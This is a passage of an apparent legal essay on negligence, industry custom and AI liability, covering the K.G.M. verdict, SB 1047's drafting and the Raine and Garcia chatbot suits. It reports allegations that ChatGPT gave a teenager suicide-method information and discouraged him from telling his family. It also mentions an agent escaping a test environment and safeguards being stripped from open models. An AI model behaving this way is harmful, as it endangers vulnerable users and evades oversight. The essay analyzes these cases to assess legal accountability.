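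The *Verdict Form* (2026) repeated the seven questions for YouTube, and the jury answered yes to all fourteen. Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two with the defence. Ten was enough because California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, holding Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. On a further *Verdict Form*, jurors found by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard of proof than usual, that each company had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. They added $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

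Both companies asked for a new trial, arguing that the claims were barred by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June 2026. According to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, her reasons were that the law does not cover the companies' own design choices and that she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. Both companies have said they will appeal.

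K.G.M.'s lawyer called the verdict a "referendum" on "an entire industry". The verdict offers some support for that description, though it is an overstatement. Each company could have pointed out that the other also had endless feeds, yet jurors found both careless. The question about a reasonable platform designer also gave jurors reason to consider industry practice. Had they taken "reasonable" to mean "typical", a company could have escaped the warning claim by showing that other platforms gave no better warning.

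As in the earlier discussion of markets, a custom deserves little deference when customers can't see the risk. The jury found that both companies knew or should have known that users would not realise the danger, and many of the users were children.

The verdict doesn't show that jurors considered an industry custom and rejected it, because none of the questions mentioned one. The main defences that Hindustan Times reported weren't about custom either. Meta blamed K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said that it resembled television more than social media, and that she had watched its endless feed of short videos for about a minute a day. YouTube was trying to distinguish itself from the industry rather than rely on the industry's practices. At one point the jury told the judge that it was struggling to agree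 about one of the defendants, so it evidently didn't treat the two companies as interchangeable.

It is also unclear which precaution the jurors had in mind. "Design or operation" could cover the feeds, the notifications, weak age checks or all of them, so a company that wanted to comply with the verdict would have to guess what to change. The finding of malice is a further complication, because jurors who think a company knowingly harmed children may give little weight to evidence about what its rivals did. They would be more sympathetic to a frontier developer that had honestly misjudged a risk.

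More juries will consider these issues. K.G.M.'s suit was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar cases are worth. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* counts more than 3,300 related cases in California state courts against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and another 2,400 in federal court. Repeated verdicts against all four companies over the same feature would be much stronger evidence that jurors will condemn a shared practice.

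### A survey of 107 decisions

Two verdicts can't show how courts usually treat industry standards. Hurwitz and Lu tried to find out by searching Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and for the names of bodies that publish technical standards. They read the results and kept 107 cases in which a court discussed such standards in a relevant way. The cases involve ladders, forklifts, bicycle helmets, power lines and many other products.

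Their main finding is that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that failing to comply is rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. The clearest exceptions come from legislation. A Michigan statute, for example, protected the makers of most federally approved drugs from liability until the state repealed it, and some states presume that a product is sound if it meets certain government standards. Complying with a standard will therefore reliably protect an AI developer only if a legislature provides that it does.

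The survey is useful, but it is not a representative sample. Hurwitz and Lu say that it is too small for econometric analysis, and they offer categories and recurring questions, not success rates. It covers only reported decisions, so it misses suits that settled without one. It also shows mainly what judges wrote about standards, often when deciding what evidence to allow. A survey of judicial opinions would hardly show it if jurors, told by a judge that compliance is only one factor, still found in favor of every company that complied.

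The way Hurwitz and Lu wrote the analysis also calls for some caution. They disclose that they gave their case summaries and outlines to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and wrote the first draft of the survey section and the section on AI. One of them then revised the draft. In their prompts, they asked the model whether it was making anything up, and told it that at least one citation was wrong and to find an example.

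At least one error seems to remain. A footnote cites a Michigan case, *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which looks like a blend of a Pennsylvania decision and a New York decision that appear separately elsewhere in the article. It is unclear from the disclosure whether the model or a person made the mistake. The main finding is probably still right, since it agrees with the Restatement and with the decisions in earlier sections, but a lawyer should check any individual case before relying on it.

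According to the survey, courts generally reject punitive damages when a company has complied with applicable standards, because compliance suggests that it did not consciously disregard the danger. A federal judge in Georgia, for example, dismissed a claim for punitive damages over a forklift that met published safety standards. Compliance could therefore save defendants a great deal of money, since punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the Tesla award and half of the award in Los Angeles.

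So custom could weaken deterrence even where it is no defence to negligence. In the warehouse example, a developer facing punitive damages on Tesla's scale would add the confirmation step if it thought it had at least a 13% chance of losing. If following the industry's standard spared it those damages, it would add the step only if it thought the chance was above 76%. A published standard would presumably help the developer avoid punitive damages more than proof that its rivals were equally lax.

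### When a jury may hear about a standard

A standard can influence jurors only if the judge lets them hear about it. Hurwitz and Lu found that many disputes about standards were disputes about evidence. Judges worry that jurors will mistake an official-looking document for the law, but they also worry about leaving jurors without guidance in a technical case.

The answer depends heavily on what a party wants to prove. The survey includes these examples:

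| Case | Purpose of the evidence | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* | To help show due care and a design defect, using international standards | Admitted it as one factor among several |
| *Fillingane v. Siemens* | To show what the industry knew in 1974, using a 1975 standard | Held that the standard could not prove this by itself |
| *Sappington v. Skyjack* | To show that a safer design was feasible, using a later standard | Allowed it |
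| *Whyte v. Stanley Works* | To show that a worker had misused a hammer, using a standard for users | Excluded it as misleading |
| *Sullivan v. Werner* | To show that a design was not defective, under strict liability | Excluded it |

*Fillingane* and *Sappington* are consistent. A standard published after an accident may show that engineers could have built a safer product earlier, but it doesn't show that everyone knew of the danger. Suppose an accident happens in 2026, and an AI standards body first recommends confirmation of dangerous commands in 2027. The injured person could probably use the recommendation to show that the step was workable, but she would need other evidence, such as the research that described the attack, to show that the developer should have known about the risk.

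*Whyte* is relevant to the kind of argument Tesla made. The judge in that case thought jurors would wrongly conclude that a private standard for using hammers bound the worker. A standard that calls for users to supervise AI agents could similarly mislead jurors, so an injured person's lawyer might ask the judge to exclude it or explain that it isn't law.

In 1890 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania made ordinary usage "the unbending test of negligence". In *Sullivan* (2023), the same court barred manufacturers from using evidence of industry standards to defend a design against a strict liability claim. It objected that such evidence turns the jury's attention to the manufacturer's conduct. That objection does not apply in a negligence case, where the jury must judge that conduct.

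Experts usually present this evidence, so judges can also control it through the federal rules, which let them exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts were more willing to admit experts who explained why a standard applied and then worked through it, and sometimes excluded those who only mentioned one. An expert who cites no standard may still testify. This helps plaintiffs in AI cases because a suitable standard often won't exist.

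Judges also tend to let the jury hear evidence when they doubt whether it is admissible. In her rulings on evidence in the Tesla case, Judge Bloom wrote that a court should exclude evidence before trial only if it is clearly inadmissible on every possible ground.

### What lay people mean by "reasonable"

Psychologists and legal scholars have tested how ordinary people use "reasonable", the word that jurors must apply. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), Kevin Tobia asked participants about the average, the ideal and the reasonable amount of various things. On average, participants said that a reasonable delay before a criminal trial was ten weeks, the ideal delay was seven weeks and the actual average was seventeen. For several other quantities, the reasonable amount also fell between what people thought was average and what they thought was ideal.

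On those figures, the reasonable delay is 30% of the way from the ideal to the average:

(10 − 7) ÷ (17 − 7) = 0.3.

If jurors thought about AI testing in the same way, an industry's habits would lower their standard but not determine it. Suppose they believed that a developer should ideally try 3,000 attacks on an agent before release, and that developers typically try 200. The jurors would expect 2,160 attacks, which is 30% of the way from 3,000 to 200, so a developer that tried only the typical 200 would fall far short. If developers typically tried 2,000, the jurors would expect 2,700, so a lax industry would still face an easier standard than a careful one.

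The 30% comes from a question about court delays, so the proportion could be quite different for software. Many precautions are also all or nothing. If no developer requires confirmation of dangerous commands, there is no halfway point between the custom and the ideal, and jurors have to choose one or the other.

Christopher Jaeger's *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021) deals more directly with negligence, using experiments that compared the influence of custom with that of costs and benefits. When participants had information about both, custom affected their judgments more. This result counts against the expectation that juries will apply the Hand formula.

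It's less clear that jurors give custom more weight than their instructions do, because the instructions don't assign it any particular weight. California's instruction lets jurors consider custom and decide how much it matters. A juror who treats custom as nearly decisive has arguably followed that instruction, as long as she doesn't treat it as automatically conclusive. Jurors probably do give custom more weight than economists would, and a judge who wanted to change that would have to add to the standard instruction.

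Experiments also leave out much of what happens at a trial. A participant typically reads a short scenario, while the Los Angeles jurors heard about a month of testimony and argument, according to Hindustan Times, including Mark Zuckerberg's defense of his company, and deliberated for nine days. Group discussion could lead jurors to give custom less weight if one of them asks why nobody in the industry took an obvious precaution, or more weight if several are reluctant to call a whole industry careless. A useful experiment would show mock juries the same AI accident and vary how many developers had taken the precaution and whether the defendant's own engineers had recommended it.

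## SB 1047 and the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Jurors get little help with the word "reasonable", but a legislature can tell them what to consider. California's legislature tried to do so for frontier developers in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill dealt with "critical harms", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The warehouse accident in earlier sections, with $100 million of damage, would have fallen below the $500 million threshold.

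Early drafts of SB 1047 required developers to be justifiably confident that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk. The final text required reasonable care, as ordinary negligence law does. Successive drafts also gave steadily less legal force to other developers' practices, a change that attracted less attention.

### The wording from February to August

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill. Wiener introduced the first, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on February 7. Under this version, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications.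 A developer that couldn't exclude this could still train the model, but it had to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut the model down, and meet several other duties. It also had to refrain from training or releasing the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

This first version already used the phrase "reasonable assurance," though less prominently. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would either avoid producing a hazardous model or have enough safeguards to prevent critical harm.

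On April 16 the determination became an optional "limited duty exemption" in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), but the developer still had to reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazard. By early June, a developer seeking the exemption instead had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, and the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". That wording appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing.

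The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exemption put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they had to judge a model before training it but couldn't test it until they had trained it. The Chamber exaggerated when it said this would stop them from training frontier models, since a developer could skip the exemption and accept the other duties. But the committee agreed that the timing was confusing and abolished the exemption. Every developer of a covered model would now need a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm.

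The committee also tightened the rule on release. It looked up "refrain" in Merriam-Webster and worried that the word might only require a developer to try its best not to release a dangerous model. Its amendment said that a developer "shall not" release one.

The last big change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. It came on August 15, when the bill left its final Assembly committee by 11 votes to 3, according to FastDemocracy. The Assembly passed the final text, the enrolled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), on August 28, and the Senate passed it the next day.

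| Version | What the developer had to do | Role of other developers' practices |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or accept further duties | Compulsory, for developers with those further duties |
| April 16 | The same, but as an optional exemption | Compulsory, for developers without the exemption |
| Early June | "Provide reasonable assurance" to get the exemption | Compulsory, for developers without the exemption |
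| Committee text, June 18 | Write a protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Relevant to the annual review of the protocol |
| Final text | "Take reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk | Something to consider, and one factor in judging care |

The effect of the August amendment is clearest in the clause on testing. The June version required the protocol to identify tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk. The final text required it to identify a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model did. If the best available tests couldn't detect the danger, no developer could satisfy the June wording, but one that tested carefully could satisfy the final wording. The asbestos cases left a similar gap in a company's duty to test.

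### How the bill treated custom

The February version of SB 1047 required a developer that couldn't make the safety determination to "implement all covered guidance". This included the precautions and testing procedures of "developers of comparable models", so industry custom would have been a compulsory minimum. It also included practices generally recognised by experts in universities and nonprofit organisations, and the safety standards of standard-setting bodies. The April version removed those outside sources and left industry practice and government guidance, so a consensus among outside experts could no longer have forced developers to adopt a precaution that none of them used.

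Another clause in the February bill went further than *Borel*. It treated a risk as reasonably foreseeable if any developer of a comparable model had already identified it, even if that developer had not published its discovery. A company that ignored such a risk could not rely on its safety determination. The clause would have been hard on a developer that had no way to learn of the discovery. It was removed along with the exemption in June.

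By August a developer only had to "consider industry best practices" and guidance from bodies such as the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, called "shall consider" a weak standard in *Guide to SB 1047*. He read the clause as saying that these practices help define what is reasonable, but that no one has to follow them. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) therefore overstated the requirement when it described adherence to NIST's standards as an element of reasonable care.

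The final bill also listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol
- whether the protocol, both as written and as carried out, was worse than, similar to or better than those of rivals with equally powerful models
- how carefully it had investigated, recorded, assessed and managed the risks of critical harm

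All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". They came from a list in the February bill, which a new state agency was to consider when drafting model jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people. In the final text, they applied when the Attorney General sued a developer for breaking the new law.

The comparison with other developers would have made custom relevant in those suits in much the same way as the Restatement does. If every frontier developer omitted a precaution, the defendant could show that its protocol was comparable to the others, and a court would have to count that in the defendant's favour. But the court would also have to consider the protocol's quality and how seriously the developer had investigated the danger. A developer could therefore lose even though its rivals were no better, as Learned Hand said of the tug owners. If the comparison had been the only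 factor on the list and had been conclusive, the bill would have revived the old Pennsylvania rule from *Titus*.

In one respect, the comparison would have been more favorable to developers than ordinary evidence of custom. A negligence plaintiff usually attacks one missing precaution, but the comparison under the bill was between whole protocols. A developer with excellent security and thorough testing might have a superior protocol overall and still let its agents run dangerous commands without confirmation. If that missing step had caused the disaster, a sensible court would give the overall comparison little weight, but the bill did not require it to.

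The Attorney General would also have had better evidence than most plaintiffs. Developers would have had to publish their protocols, but they could have removed trade secrets and details that might endanger the public. The Attorney General could have demanded the complete protocol from every covered developer and compared the companies' actual practices. An injured person would have had to rely on the published versions or seek the removed material through litigation.

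Supporters of the bill often defended it by appealing to custom. The Assembly committee wrote that the risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". Wiener called it a highly reasonable bill that asked large AI companies to do what they had already committed to do, according to techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. This was a good answer to the complaint that the bill was burdensome, but a law that only enforced existing promises couldn't require a precaution that no company had promised to take. The final bill could have required one, because its duty of care was not limited to what the industry had agreed to do.

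### A model that its developer can't show to be safe

Suppose a developer trains a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in the software that runs power grids. The developer uses every known safeguard. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters what users type, checks who they are and monitors what they do. Outside testers fail to get past these defences, but the engineers can't rule out that the testers missed a weakness.

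The engineers think there is a 75% chance that the safeguards are sound. If so, the chance that someone will use the model to cause a huge blackout in the next year is 0.5%. They think there is a 25% chance of a hidden weakness, which would raise the chance of a blackout to 6.5%. A blackout would cause $20 billion in harm. Keeping the model off the market for the year would cost the developer and its customers $600 million.

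Under the Hand formula, releasing the model is unreasonable if the chance of a blackout is above 3%, because 3% of $20 billion is $600 million. The chance is below 3% if the safeguards are sound, but well above it if they have a hidden weakness.

Under the June wording, the developer needs reasonable assurance that the risk is below the line, but there is a 25% chance that it is above. The bill never attached a number to "reasonable assurance". However, an engineer who thought a bridge had a 25% chance of being unsafe would be unlikely to claim reasonable assurance that it was safe. The developer must therefore withhold the model or reduce the risk, even though it has not been careless so far.

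A court that applied the Hand formula to the question of care would probably use the average risk:

0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 6.5% = 2%.

The expected harm is then $400 million, less than the $600 million people would lose if the developer withheld the model. If those were the only two choices, release would be reasonable.

The developer usually has a third choice. It could spend the year selling the model only to customers it had investigated, such as electricity companies and established security firms. Suppose this gives up $200 million of the benefits and reduces the chance of a blackout by three-quarters, whether or not there is a hidden weakness.

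| Plan for the year | Expected harm | Benefits given up | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | $400 million | None | $400 million |
| Release to selected customers | $100 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| No release | None | $600 million | $600 million |

General release is now negligent because the developer could have prevented $300 million of expected harm at a cost of $200 million. The limited release may also satisfy the June wording, since even with a hidden weakness it would cause $325 million of expected harm, less than its $400 million of benefits.

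Reasonable assurance and reasonable care can lead to the same decision, but they differ when no limited release is practical. Reasonable assurance then favors withholding the model, while reasonable care permits release as long as the average risk stays below 3%. If the engineers thought there was a 50% chance of a hidden weakness, the average risk would be 3.5%, and release would be negligent even with every known safeguard in place.

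The standards also differ when nobody can estimate the risk. A developer that must provide assurance can't comply without evidence. Under a duty of care, the Attorney General normally has to prove a breach, so a lack of evidence helps the developer.

The final bill kept a separate ban on releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. That ban did not mention care, so a developer could not have defended a release merely by listing the safeguards it had used. But the Attorney General would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, whereas the June text also required the developer to have grounds for believing the risk was not unreasonable.

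### Whether release can itself be negligent

Ordinary negligence law has no such ban, so someone injured in the blackout would have to persuade a jury that the decision to release the model fell below the standard of care.

The developer would reply that a plaintiff must name a precaution that the developer failed to take, and that it had taken every precaution short of not selling the product. Judges are generally more comfortable deciding how a company should run its business than whether the business should exist, which they tend to leave to legislatures and customers. Jurors might also overlook the weaknesses that electricity companies had used the model to find and repair. These points have some force against a plaintiff who says that nobody should ever have released such a model.

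Proof that a developer used every available safeguard answers an argument about which safeguards were technically feasible. It has much less force against a plaintiff who says that the developer should have waited six months or started with selected customers. Waiting is itself a precaution. The radios in *The T.J. Hooper* were valuable because a captain who heard the forecast would have stayed in harbour. If nobody had invented radio, a captain who saw a gale coming could still have been careless to set out, however well he had equipped his tug. Similarly, proof that a developer used every available safeguard doesn't show that the model was safe enough to sell to everyone.

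Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion about SB 1047, although he regarded reasonable care as a flexible standard that balances costs against benefits. He wrote that if a developer could not take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards, this was "an actual physical problem with your plan", and the developer should stop until it had fixed it. A defence lawyer might answer that the developer in the example did take reasonable care over its safeguards, but that they were not good enough. The final bill weakened that defence because the developer also had a duty of care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk.

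Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are a practical test of the argument. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It accepted that a jury might therefore find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. If users can remove every safeguard after downloading a model, jurors have little conduct to judge except the decision to release it. A developer could point out that other companies also publish their models, but that would be evidence of custom, with the usual limits.

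The developer might also argue that its restraint would have achieved nothing, because a rival would soon have released a similar model and the attackers would have used that one. SB 1047 partly addressed this argument. It excluded harms from information that ordinary people could reasonably get from sources "other than a covered model", so a competitor's frontier model would not have counted as such a source.

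In an ordinary negligence suit, the developer would be disputing causation, and the strength of its argument would depend on when a rival released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If that model was already on sale, the attackers could probably have used it instead. If it was still months away, the developer would be asking the jury to excuse an actual blackout on the ground that the rival's model might have caused one later. If courts accepted this argument too readily, each company in a race could also escape liability by pointing to the others.

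A jury could therefore find that releasing a model without an adequate safeguard was negligent, though none of the decisions in earlier sections squarely holds this. The plaintiff's case is strongest if the developer knew its tests were inconclusive and could have limited the release at moderate cost. If the model was very useful and nobody could say whether the risk was large, a duty of reasonable care would help the plaintiff much less than a duty to provide reasonable assurance.

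### Weaker than the draft, or the same as the common law?

Nathan Calvin made the case for Wiener's amendment in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers could not foresee every potential harm. He wrote that "reasonable care" was the most common standard in existing tort liability and would clarify the bill's focus on testing and reducing risk.

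The unpredictability of models is an odd reason to prefer reasonable care to reasonable assurance. It makes assurance harder to provide, but it also gives people more reason to want evidence that a model is safe. Calvin's argument is more persuasive as a point about fairness, because a company that has behaved impeccably may reasonably object to a law it can't obey without abandoning its product.

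Some of the bill's opponents thought that developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. According to a Brookings article, a group of Caltech researchers called this degree of confidence "virtually impossible". The article describes the criticism as a misrepresentation, because the bill then said that it did not require full or practical certainty. It adds that the misunderstanding probably contributed to the removal of the reasonable assurance standard.

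The Brookings piece was right about the text, but the researchers' worry had some basis because, as the piece acknowledged, developers can't easily discover everything a frontier model can do. In the blackout example, the developer falls short of reasonable assurance even though no one demands certainty. The researchers' criticism would have been even fairer in February, when the bill referred to excluding a "possibility" and had no disclaimer.

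The Brookings analysis said that reasonable assurance had probably required more of developers, but that reasonable care had hundreds of years of precedent behind it. It predicted "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". The loss of rigour is easy to see, but the gain in certainty is more doubtful. Lawyers would have been familiar with the standard, but those centuries of precedent included almost nothing about frontier AI, so they would not have known how a jury would apply it.

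Mowshowitz called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard" than reasonable assurance, but also said it was the standard that already applied to everyone. The amendment therefore weakened the earlier draft, but the final bill still restated the existing duty and added new obligations, including published protocols and annual audits. Mowshowitz thought the main differences after a disaster would be that a court could consider the protocol and risk assessment, and that the Attorney General would clearly be able to sue.

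Mowshowitz also explained reasonable care by quoting an answer from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which described the standard as often "benchmarked against current industry best practices". That fairly describes how many people use the phrase, but it could mislead a developer into thinking it only had to keep up with its rivals. The words "not conclusive" in the final bill would have corrected that impression.

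Anthropic had asked for changes in a "Support if Amended" letter, and Mowshowitz thought many of the August amendments followed the company's suggestions. Techyes reported that after the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He was judging the bill as a whole, so his statement doesn't show whether he thought reasonable care was a weaker duty or a clearer one.

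Another August amendment, which limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, may have weakened the bill more. The Brookings analysis called this the most significant amendment and attributed it to a request from Anthropic. It overstated the effect in saying that the Attorney General could no longer sue before a critical harm was imminent. The final text listed court orders separately from penalties and did not attach the same condition to them. Calvin described the bar for such an order as high but reachable.

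The two amendments reinforced each other. A duty to provide assurance is most useful before release, when nobody has been hurt and a court can ask what evidence of safety the developer has. If penalties require a disaster or an imminent threat, the parties will usually argue about whether the developer behaved reasonably, whichever phrase the law contains. The penalties were also modest. The maximum for a first violation was $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing power, though the Attorney General could also seek damages.

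### The veto and the laws that followed

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to Brookings. The veto left the ordinary duty of care in place, since the bill provided that its obligations would add to those under other laws. A plaintiff in California can't cite the four considerations as law, but can still ask a jury to compare the defendant's safety policy with its rivals' policies and to examine how well the defendant investigated the risk. The main losses were the Attorney General's power to sue under the bill and the evidence that compulsory protocols and audits would have produced.

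Later legislation restored some of that evidence. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from leading AI experts to guide the state's policies, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, another bill by Wiener. According to MultiState (2025), it requires developers of the most powerful models to publish and file an account of their testing and precautions, report critical safety incidents to the state and respect whistleblower protections. These duties to disclose and report are quite different from SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care. Before passing the law, the legislature softened it with amendments that reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements developers made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

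Before the governor signed New York's RAISE Act, MultiState described it as similar to the final version of California's SB 53. The two states differ over which incidents developers must report. The San Francisco Public Press explains that New York's rule covers an incident that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so it can include events that haven't yet hurt anyone. California limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

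That difference could affect a negligence case. Suppose an agent escapes from a test environment in March without doing damage, and a similar agent from the same developer causes a blackout in September. A report of the March escape would be strong evidence that the developer could have foreseen the blackout. If the law did not require a report, the plaintiff would have to suspect that the escape had happened and then find evidence of it in the company's internal records.

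## The first negligence suits over chatbots

Families who have sued chatbot developers over suicides relied on chat logs, the companies' published rules and public statements by former employees, because they had no official incident reports to cite. Two of the earliest cases are *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal court in Florida, and *Raine v. OpenAI*, in a California state court. *Raine* shows in detail how a plaintiff can argue for a standard of care with almost no reference to what other developers do.

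### Garcia and a settlement before trial

In *Garcia*, a mother alleged that her son became dependent on a role-playing chatbot and had "highly sexual interactions" with it, and that the resulting harm led to his suicide. The developer, Character Technologies, asked the court to dismiss the case, but in 2025 the judge allowed the negligence claim to proceed. According to Fathom, an organisation that wants experts to define reasonable care for AI, the judge did so because the mother alleged that the developers knew of the product's inherent risks and so created a foreseeable risk by releasing it to the public.

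At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would make a valid claim. The ruling therefore did not decide whether the company had been careless, and neither side had to prove what other chatbot companies did. Ramakrishnan treats it as early evidence that people injured by egregious chatbot behaviour will be able to reach a jury, but the evidence is modest because Garcia had not yet had to prove anything.

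In January 2026, Bloomberg Law reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related suits, as Ramakrishnan notes. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but it leaves no finding about breach that a later plaintiff could use.

Garcia's claim also depended on her son's death. Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical developer that carelessly releases a chatbot, which then has sexual conversations with a child and causes severe emotional distress. If the child suffers no physical injury, they probably have no claim under existing negligence law, which recognises a duty to avoid emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Without a duty, the court wouldn't consider breach, so proof that every other developer blocked such conversations wouldn't help.

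### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The family's law firm, Edelson PC, detailed the negligence theory in an amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*. The Raines would have to prove its allegations about OpenAI's conduct.

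Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. The Raines allege that it became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to draft a suicide note. The model was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age. According to the Raines, no safeguard ended a conversation or notified his parents.

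The Raines say that a reasonable company would have tested GPT-4o comprehensively before release and given it consistent safety rules. It would also have stopped conversations about suicide and self-harm, verified users' ages and offered parental controls. In their failure-to-warn claim, the Raines add that OpenAI should have told families that users could become dependent on ChatGPT and that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. "Comprehensive" testing is vague, but most of these precautions are specific enough for a jury to consider their cost and effect.

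### Proving care from OpenAI's own rules

The negligence counts refer to "a reasonably prudent technology company" but do not mention any other chatbot developer's safeguards. Edelson PC instead relies mainly on what OpenAI had done.

From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines called for ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the company replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec. For mental health topics, the new rules told ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support and to provide crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and moved them to a section on taking extra care. The revised rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

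OpenAI used this precaution for nearly two years, so it was plainly feasible. That history would also weaken a defence based on custom. Even if OpenAI showed that its rivals' chatbots kept talking to suicidal users, jurors could ask why it had dropped a stricter rule just before launching a new product.

The Raines may be overstating how strict the old rule was. They read it as forbidding any discussion of suicide, but it covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A request for instructions would probably fall under that rule, but a teenager's statement that life felt meaningless might not. OpenAI could also argue that refusal alone is a poor response to someone in distress. That might justify continuing the conversation, but not supplying information about suicide methods, which the later rules did not permit either.

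Courts also have a reason not to treat a company's discarded policy as a legal minimum. If plaintiffs could win just by showing that a developer had relaxed a strict rule, lawyers would advise developers not to adopt strict rules. A jury can avoid that problem by considering why the company made the change. This would help OpenAI if mental health experts had recommended the change, but hurt it if, as the Raines allege, the aim was to keep people using ChatGPT for longer.

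The Raines also point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. This shows that OpenAI knew how to make a chatbot refuse, but recognising a request for the full text of a named book is easier than recognising disguised suicidal intent.

The Raines' evidence about testing is more persuasive. In August 2025 OpenAI published test results for its next major model, GPT-5, alongside GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but 73.5% when the tests had several rounds of conversation. The Raines infer that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although it had designed the product for long conversations. If so, the tests resembled the shipyard survey in the asbestos litigation, which mostly covered workers who had not been exposed long enough to fall ill. But the 2025 scores don't show everything OpenAI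 did in the spring of 2024, so the Raines would need its internal records to prove how it tested the model.

In the same month, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that some safeguards might not work during longer conversations. The negligence claim depends partly on when the company learned this. If it knew before April 2025, it could have fixed the problem or warned families while Adam was alive. If it found out later, the Raines would have to show that proper testing would have revealed the weakness earlier.

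Outside guidance plays a smaller part. In September 2025 a group of clinicians wrote a letter recommending a standard reply for any user who expressed suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT would say that it wasn't human and couldn't provide the support the person needed, then direct them to someone they trusted or to 988, the American crisis line. The letter helps show that a simple response was workable, but it came five months after Adam's death, so it doesn't show that OpenAI had ignored professional advice.

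The Raines allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's release because of competition from Google. They say Altman moved the launch to the day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. If rivals' launch dates determine how long companies spend on testing, the industry's usual amount of testing is poor evidence of how much is enough.

Arguing from a company's own rules makes sense when an industry is young. Hurwitz and Lu observe that when a technology is new, companies keep their knowledge private and formal standards are scarce. The Raines could read OpenAI's published rules and their son's chat logs, but they could not easily find out how a rival's chatbot had handled similar conversations.

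### What it would cost to interrupt a conversation

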